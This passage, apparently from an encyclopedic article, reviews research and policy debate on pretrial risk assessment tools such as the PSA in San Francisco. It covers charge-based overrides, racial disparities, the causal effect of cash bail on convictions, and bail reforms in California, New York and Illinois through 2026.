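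The sample was also small and came from one office's clients over about a year. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* (Skog and Lacoe, 2021), a California Policy Lab study, covered 13,411 assessed people whom police booked between May 2016 and the end of 2019. The charge rules changed the recommendation for 26% of those released before their cases ended and 33% of those detained throughout, or about 28% overall. That figure includes people whose recommendations changed because of charges that later led to convictions, so the share affected by unproven charges must have been lower in this group. But Skog and Lacoe left out people whose charges the district attorney had rejected entirely, and overbooking may have been most common among them.

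Lum and colleagues also object that the charge rules may mislead judges. Local officials chose the lists as a matter of policy, but a judge who reads "Release Not Recommended" may take it as a statistical finding about the defendant. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use the PSA, makes the reasonable argument for such rules that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and might otherwise be released with little or no monitoring. The current charge also has some predictive value. In Skog and Lacoe's data, 31% of released people booked on a violent charge had a new violent arrest, compared with 13% of other released people. That difference supports using the charge in a prediction, but it does not show that everyone booked for robbery should receive the strictest recommendation.

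Lum and colleagues had no data on what judges did. Skog and Lacoe found that judges kept people in jail through the first hearing in 73% of cases marked "Release Not Recommended" and 30% of cases in which the tool recommended release. The two groups also differed in their records and charges, so the tool's influence on judges may be much smaller than that gap.

Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to stay in jail for the whole pretrial period, but this difference disappeared when Skog and Lacoe compared people with the same recommendation. Their comparison would miss any bias in the booking charges behind the recommendation. In *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Disparities From Arrest to Sentencing*, Kotlaja, Jensen and colleagues (2026) studied 19,308 San Francisco jail bookings from 2015 to 2023. They found that Black people had 41% higher odds of pretrial detention than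 White people after accounting for factors such as the number and seriousness of charges, but not for PSA results.

### Remedies and a redesigned tool

Lum and colleagues suggest involving a defence advocate earlier to challenge weak charges, but concede that police have usually not written their report by then. They also propose tracking how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges, and whether this varies by race or over time. An officer who understands the tool could use a heavier charge to keep someone in jail, so Lum and colleagues want police departments to hold officers accountable if they routinely book people on excessive charges. They add that judges should know which part of a recommendation comes from policy.

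Arnold Ventures had redesigned the system for using the scores before the study appeared. The new grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, sets only the conditions of release, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for detention. Charge rules are now optional guidance. APPR describes adding them as a policy decision and advises courts to limit exceptions. An inflated charge can still lead to stricter conditions, but the grid no longer recommends detention. Courts can choose whether to adopt the new version.

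San Francisco kept the old four-step system, which was still in place in 2021, and made it stricter. Skog and Lacoe report that the city added two sets of charges to the automatic exclusion list in 2017, including gun possession by people barred from having guns, and added five more gun charges in 2019.

The fairness results resemble those in the COMPAS dispute. When new-arrest scores of 4 or more were counted as high risk, the false positive rate was 46% for Black defendants, 33% for White defendants and 24% for Latino defendants. Similar shares of the high-scoring defendants in each group, between 63% and 68%, were arrested again. The score for missing court had a different problem. Among people who scored 4, 49% of Black defendants attended every hearing, compared with 32% of White defendants, so the same score overstated Black defendants' risk relative to White defendants'.

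### From advice to automatic release

Changes in bail law soon made the PSA more important. From January 2018, a state court ruling, *Humphrey*, required San Francisco judges to consider what a defendant could afford when setting bail. Judges responded by releasing more people to intensive supervision, according to the California Policy Lab's *New Research Shows How CA Supreme Court’s Recent Decision on Bail Reform* (2021). *Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in San Francisco* reports that electronic monitoring before trial grew from about 75 cases a year before 2018 to more than 1,650 in 2021.

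In a separate case, *Buffin et al v. City and County of San Francisco et al* (2019), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the sheriff from using a fixed list of bail amounts that kept people in jail because they could not pay. Under the injunction, which took effect in January 2020, the sheriff must release a person on the conditions the PSA recommends if no judge has ruled within 18 hours of booking. Police can ask for another 12 hours. The rule does not apply to people booked on certain serious charges or marked "Release Not Recommended".

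Under the injunction, the booking charge directly affected people's freedom. Someone booked for having a gun while barred from owning one would lose the right to automatic release, even if a prosecutor later dropped the charge. Lum and colleagues had measured changes in advice to judges, but the same rules could now determine who stayed in jail before a judge had looked at the case.

When HRDAG (2020) announced the study, it noted that Boudin was by then the city's newly elected district attorney. In its *Pretrial Release Conditions and Detention Policy* (2020), the San Francisco District Attorney's Office told prosecutors to start from release without conditions and consider stricter options only if that was inadequate. The office kept the PSA, and in a later policy it told the prosecutor charging a case to consider it alongside police reports and other information (San Francisco District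 Attorney's Office, 2022). The PSA recommendation would be based on the same charges that prosecutor was reviewing.

San Francisco was still using the PSA in 2025, when the nonprofit SF Pretrial completed 8,134 assessments, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026). The court said it had lost confidence in SF Pretrial and wanted the city's Adult Probation Department to take over pretrial services. Part of the dispute was over the difference between an arrest and a charge. According to the sheriff's figures, 94% of SF Pretrial's clients in 2025 were not brought before a court on a new charge or for violating probation or parole. The court counted new arrests instead and found none in 69.5% of cases. Its arrest count may have been too high because it assumed that clients stayed under supervision until their cases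 ended.

By September 2026, SF Pretrial had mostly stopped taking new clients and no replacement was ready, Solinsky Duryea (2026) reported in *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready*. The state's bail law had changed again in April, when the California Supreme Court limited bail amounts for people accused of non-violent offences. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, linked the ruling to a sharp fall in the city's jail population, which stood at 978 on 5 September. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins objected that the ruling made it harder to hold repeat offenders, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *CA ruling making it difficult to keep repeat nonviolent offenders in custody* (2026).

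## Academics, campaigners and the place of risk scores in bail reform

Reformers promoted risk scores as a replacement for cash bail, and Lum had also studied the harm that cash bail does. As Koppel et al. recount, researchers for the Vera Institute of Justice found in 1963 that defendants held before trial did worse in court. That alone does little to show that detention hurt their cases, because judges may set bail more often when the defendant was already likely to lose. To account for this, Lum and Baiocchi (2017), in *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants*, compared similar people in New York City who happened to face different judges.

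### What bail does to a case

Their data covered the felony and misdemeanour cases that a public defender agency handled from start to finish in 2015, except those that ended at the first hearing. For each defendant, they calculated how often the judge released other people on the same charge without bail, compared with other judges in the same part of the city. They then used near-far matching to pair defendants of the same sex who faced the same charge in the same area and were as alike as possible in age, race, income and recent record, but whose judges differed as much as possible in strictness. If judges are assigned largely at random, a difference in convictions within the pairs should come from the bail decision.

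The study estimated the effect by dividing the difference in conviction rates between strict and lenient judges' defendants by the difference in how often the judges set bail. For example, if strict judges set bail for 5 more defendants per hundred than lenient judges do, and 1.7 more of their defendants per hundred are convicted, the effect is 1.7 divided by 5, or 0.34, which was the study's estimate. This means that for every 100 defendants who had bail set only because they saw a stricter judge, 34 more pleaded guilty or lost at trial, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 49.

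The evidence was stronger for misdemeanours, with 37 extra convictions per 100, than for felonies, where the estimate was 22 and the interval included zero. The result applies only to borderline defendants, whom some judges would release and others would not. It also depends on judges being assigned roughly at random. Lum and Baiocchi calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result away only if it raised the odds of seeing a strict judge by about a third and the odds of conviction by about half.

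HRDAG's *How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts* presents the 34% figure as a comparison between people who could not pay bail and people who went free. But the study measured the effect of setting bail, whether or not the defendant paid it, so the effect of jail itself could be larger. A journal version, written with Erwin Ma of the New York Legal Aid Society, appeared in October 2017.

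At a 2018 workshop that Lum ran with Elizabeth Bender, a Legal Aid lawyer, an innocent man who had been unable to afford bail described why people in his position plead guilty, which is often the quickest way out of jail. Bender added that visiting a client at the Rikers Island jail meant a two-hour bus ride each way for a 30-minute meeting.

If detention produces convictions, a score that wrongly keeps someone in jail can do the same damage as bail they cannot afford. The PSA counts past convictions, so a person who pleads guilty to get home will also be rated riskier if arrested again. Lum also published a comment on using algorithms to correct judges, *Limitations of mitigating judicial bias with machine learning*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2017.

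### Two public statements

According to Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* (2018), several national associations of public defenders and defence lawyers called in May 2017 for validated risk assessment in every jurisdiction. Reformers were already starting to disagree. In July 2018, more than 100 civil rights and community groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, published a joint statement against the tools. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* lists 119 signatories, which do not include HRDAG, Lum's employer at the time.

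The groups wanted courts to stop requiring money for release and to free most defendants without using a risk score. Vanita Gupta, who led the Leadership Conference, said arrest data might reveal more about police and prosecutors than about defendants, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018).

The statement also set conditions for places that used the tools anyway. A tool should never recommend detention. If it did not recommend release, the defendant should get a prompt hearing with a lawyer, where the prosecution would have to prove a specific risk by clear and convincing evidence. Tools should report the chance of success rather than failure, and courts should withdraw any tool that did not measurably reduce detention. The groups added that a tool did not have to predict arrests, and that leaving them out would avoid much of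 the measurement bias Lum described.

Barabas, Benjamin and other academics (2019) took a harder line in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns*. They told an Illinois Supreme Court commission that the tools' problems had no technical solution and that it should turn to other reforms. They began by pointing out that the law requires judges to assess whether a defendant will flee or seriously harm someone, but many tools predict any missed hearing or any new arrest. Some merge the two into a single risk of "failure". Colorado's tool counted any new criminal filing as a risk to public safety, even one for a traffic stop.

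They also argued that violence before trial is too rare to predict, and that the data are distorted. Police make an arrest in fewer than half of reported violent crimes and fewer than a quarter of reported property crimes. Black people are 83% more likely than White people to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27, although the two groups use it at similar rates.

Lum shared the concern about data, but she was not among the 18 people who signed the Illinois letter of 30 June. A version with 27 signatories followed in July. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced that this version had gone to California, Los Angeles and Missouri, but named only two signatories, its directors Martha Minow and Jonathan Zittrain. The announcement therefore does not show that Lum signed the July version.

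### How rare violence changes the argument

The academics' best-known figure was about the PSA's flag for new violent crime. In the data its developers used, 92% of people with the flag and 98% of people without it had no violent arrest while awaiting trial. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 defendants, assuming the tool flags 100 of them.

| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
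| Flagged | 8 | 92 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 882 |

The flag makes 110 wrong predictions here, wrongly flagging 92 people and missing 18. Predicting that nobody will be violent would be wrong only 26 times. That is why Barabas and colleagues said a tool built purely for accuracy would never flag anyone. To be correct for half the people it flags and still catch the same eight people, the flag could wrongly flag only eight others.

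Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle published *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* in the New York Times in July 2019. They reported that judges feared releasing someone who then did "something horrible", and argued that a risk label alone encouraged judges to overestimate the danger. They noted that Washington, DC, released 94% of defendants, and that only 2% of those released were arrested for a violent crime before trial.

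Two days later, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'* that the tools estimate who is riskier than whom. In the table, people with the flag are four times as likely to have a violent arrest as people without it. That undermines the academics' broader claim that no tool can distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's, at least for comparisons between groups.

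Both sides are describing the same numbers, but how much each number matters depends on the decision. A ranking may be enough to decide who gets extra help or more frequent check-ins. A judge considering jail needs to know how likely violence is, and 8% is low. Jailing all 100 flagged people would prevent at most eight violent arrests, and the other 18 would still happen.

Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin also corrected some of the academics' generalisations. The PSA's formula is public, and the tool scores the risk of missing court separately from the risk of new crime and uses past convictions rather than past arrests. The three attributed the use of arrests as an outcome to the studies that test the tools, but this defence is weaker, because the PSA's developers had also used new arrests to decide what counted as risk. Police decisions can also enter the score through the current charge, which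 the violence flag takes into account, as San Francisco's overbooking problem shows.

Supporters' strongest argument for risk scores concerned how judges decide without them. Judges already consider criminal history, often within minutes, and they can see a defendant's race. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. The article also says that algorithms would be 20% more accurate, but the study's figure is the share of judges who made such mistakes, not the gain in accuracy.

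### Lum's advice to courts

Lum's most direct link to court policy was the MacArthur Foundation's Pretrial Risk Management Project, which gave practical guidance to people working in the courts. She directed it with Logan Koepke and David Robinson of the research group Upturn and the psychologist and law professor John Monahan. Its members included people who disagreed in public about the tools, such as Sarah Desmarais, who defended them, and Vincent Southerland, who signed the academics' letter to Illinois.

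Koepke and Robinson, who thanked Lum for her help with their article, warned of "zombie predictions", which occur when a tool trained on defendants released under old rules is still used after the rules change. Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and text-message reminders then cut that to 12%. Until someone updates the tool, it will still put their risk at 20%, and judges may impose conditions that the reminders have made unnecessary.

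In 2019 Desmarais and Evan Lowder wrote a primer on risk assessment for judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. HRDAG says Lum and her colleague Tarak Shah contributed significantly to it. The primer says scores should inform judges without replacing them, and that where to draw the line between "low" and "high" risk is a policy choice. It also cites a 2018 survey in which more than 80% of public defenders thought the tools made racial disparities worse. The survey recorded the opinions of lawyers who work with the tools' results and did not measure the disparities.

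In a brief for the MacArthur project, *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Chouldechova and Lum (2020) doubted that more complex models would predict much better than existing ones, because arrests and missed hearings involve a lot of chance. Simple models based on age and criminal record often do about as well as complicated ones. More data might not help either, and could make things worse. If cameras detected minor breaches of release conditions that would otherwise go unnoticed, more people would count as failures. Future tools would then predict more failure, and courts could use those predictions to justify more supervision or detention.

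Chouldechova and Lum gave courts a list of questions to ask before adopting a tool. Several reflect the problems Lum and Shah had found in New York, such as who is represented in the data, what exactly the tool predicts, and whether anyone adjusted the points by hand. Others concern the defendant's rights, for instance whether the interview that supplies the data respects them. Chouldechova and Lum also wanted follow-up studies to check whether jail populations and racial disparities had fallen after a tool came into use.

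This advice is more conditional than the academics' statement. Chouldechova and Lum agreed that biased records would produce biased predictions, but they accepted that a jurisdiction might adopt a tool after weighing the drawbacks. They also saw value in adapting a model built on a large population to a small county with little data, and in estimating a person's risk under different release conditions. A current tool might estimate that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. The proposed model might estimate 30% with no help and 15% with reminders, which would give the judge a reason to send reminders.

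Such a model would be harder to build than an ordinary score. Courts tend to give strict conditions to people they already consider risky, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. The model would need to separate the effect of the condition from the reasons for imposing it, much as the bail study did with judges. If it predicted arrests, it would still reflect any bias in policing.

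The Illinois letter dismissed attempts to reduce disparities in a tool's predictions because they leave the distorted data unchanged. Johndrow and Lum had proposed a method with a similar aim in 2017 and admitted that it could not correct bias in arrests within each racial group. Lum was therefore open to partial fixes, provided that courts understood which problems remained.

### The Pretrial Justice Institute reverses its position

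The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had promoted risk assessment, turned against it in 2020. Its paper *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gave a commitment to racial equity as the main reason. The institute also argued that the tools could not predict the outcomes that mattered. Only 3% of people released on felony charges miss court and are still missing a year later, yet the tools count every missed hearing as a similar failure. The PSA's score for missing court had an AUC of 0.644, which the institute thought too low to justify restricting anyone's freedom.

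The institute also objected to how courts used the scores. Among counties with a tool, 73% said they used it to decide between release and detention. No research showed that a particular score called for a particular kind of supervision. As evidence of racial bias, the institute cited the gap in false positive rates from Picard and colleagues' New York study. It did not mention in that passage that Picard and colleagues wanted courts to keep the scores for serious charges.

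Researchers answered with an open letter, which became *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). Monahan had been one of Lum's co-directors, and the nineteen scholars who endorsed the letter included Sandra Mayson, another member of the MacArthur project. The researchers accepted that any assessment based on official records would contain some bias, but said a judge's decision would too. They argued that a formula at least makes the weight of each factor visible, and that officials can change it more easily than they can change a judge's habits.

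On detention, they cited studies in which judges who used risk assessments released more people than judges who did not. They argued that where release had not increased, it often would have if judges had followed the recommendations. That qualification matters because New York's judges release far fewer people without conditions than their tool recommends.

They also said critics could not show that the tools worsened racial disparities without comparing decisions made with and without them. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to claims that the tools reduce disparities. They cited *Layers of Bias*, which Lum wrote with Eckhouse and others, when they recommended testing tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reported offending as well as arrests. Campaigners against the tools have also included Lum's studies in their reading lists, so both sides have drawn on her work.

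A study of the PSA in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, by the research organisation MDRC supports neither side's larger claims. *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Porter, Redcross and Miratrix, 2020) summarises the results. After the county adopted the tool as part of a wider reform, it released more people before trial. The researchers found no evidence of a change in how many people attended all their hearings or faced new charges, even though a larger share of defendants in the later period were charged with felonies.

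Most of the changes in release conditions happened before staff had completed the risk report, so the wider reform was probably responsible for them, rather than the score. The study found no evidence that the tool had widened or narrowed racial disparities in detention. Black and White defendants with the same risk level received similar treatment, but Black defendants were more likely to be rated high risk. Porter and colleagues say nobody can tell how much of that difference reflects conduct and how much reflects biased records. Equal treatment within each risk level could therefore still pass on any bias in the scores.

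### California's S.B. 10 and bail policy since

California's legislature passed S.B. 10 in 2018 to replace cash bail with a system based on risk assessment. Some of cash bail's strongest opponents fought the bill. In its 2018 comments on the proposed court rules under S.B. 10, Human Rights Watch notes that several original co-sponsors came to oppose the bill, and objects that it gave judges too much unchecked discretion. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, a coalition used the civil rights groups' statement to press for major changes to the rules. The bill also prompted the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, to write a report on risk assessment tools.

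The bail industry put S.B. 10 on hold by forcing a referendum. Voters rejected the law as Proposition 25 in November 2020, so it never took effect. It is hard to tell from the vote what people thought of the risk scores, because those who wanted to keep cash bail and those who distrusted its replacement could both vote no.

California counties continued to use risk tools. A separate law, *SB36* (2019), required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by January 2021 and at least every three years afterwards, using recent local data where available. Chouldechova and Lum also recommended local validation, in a brief published after the law passed. The state Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling on bail amounts restricts cash bail without requiring a risk score.

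New York also reduced its use of cash bail without making release depend on a prediction of new crime. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Understanding the Impact of New York Bail Reform*, the state's reform substantially reduced the jail population, and studies consistently found no effect on overall crime or re-arrests. But judges still set bail where the law allowed it and rarely considered what defendants could pay. Racial disparities in the jails may have grown, which can happen when cash bail is removed for minor charges and the people who remain eligible for it are disproportionately Black.

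Illinois went further and abolished cash bail in September 2023. Its judges may consult a validated risk tool but cannot deny release based on the tool alone. Federal policy has since moved in the other direction. In August 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to list places that had largely ended cash bail for crimes threatening public safety, and told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places.
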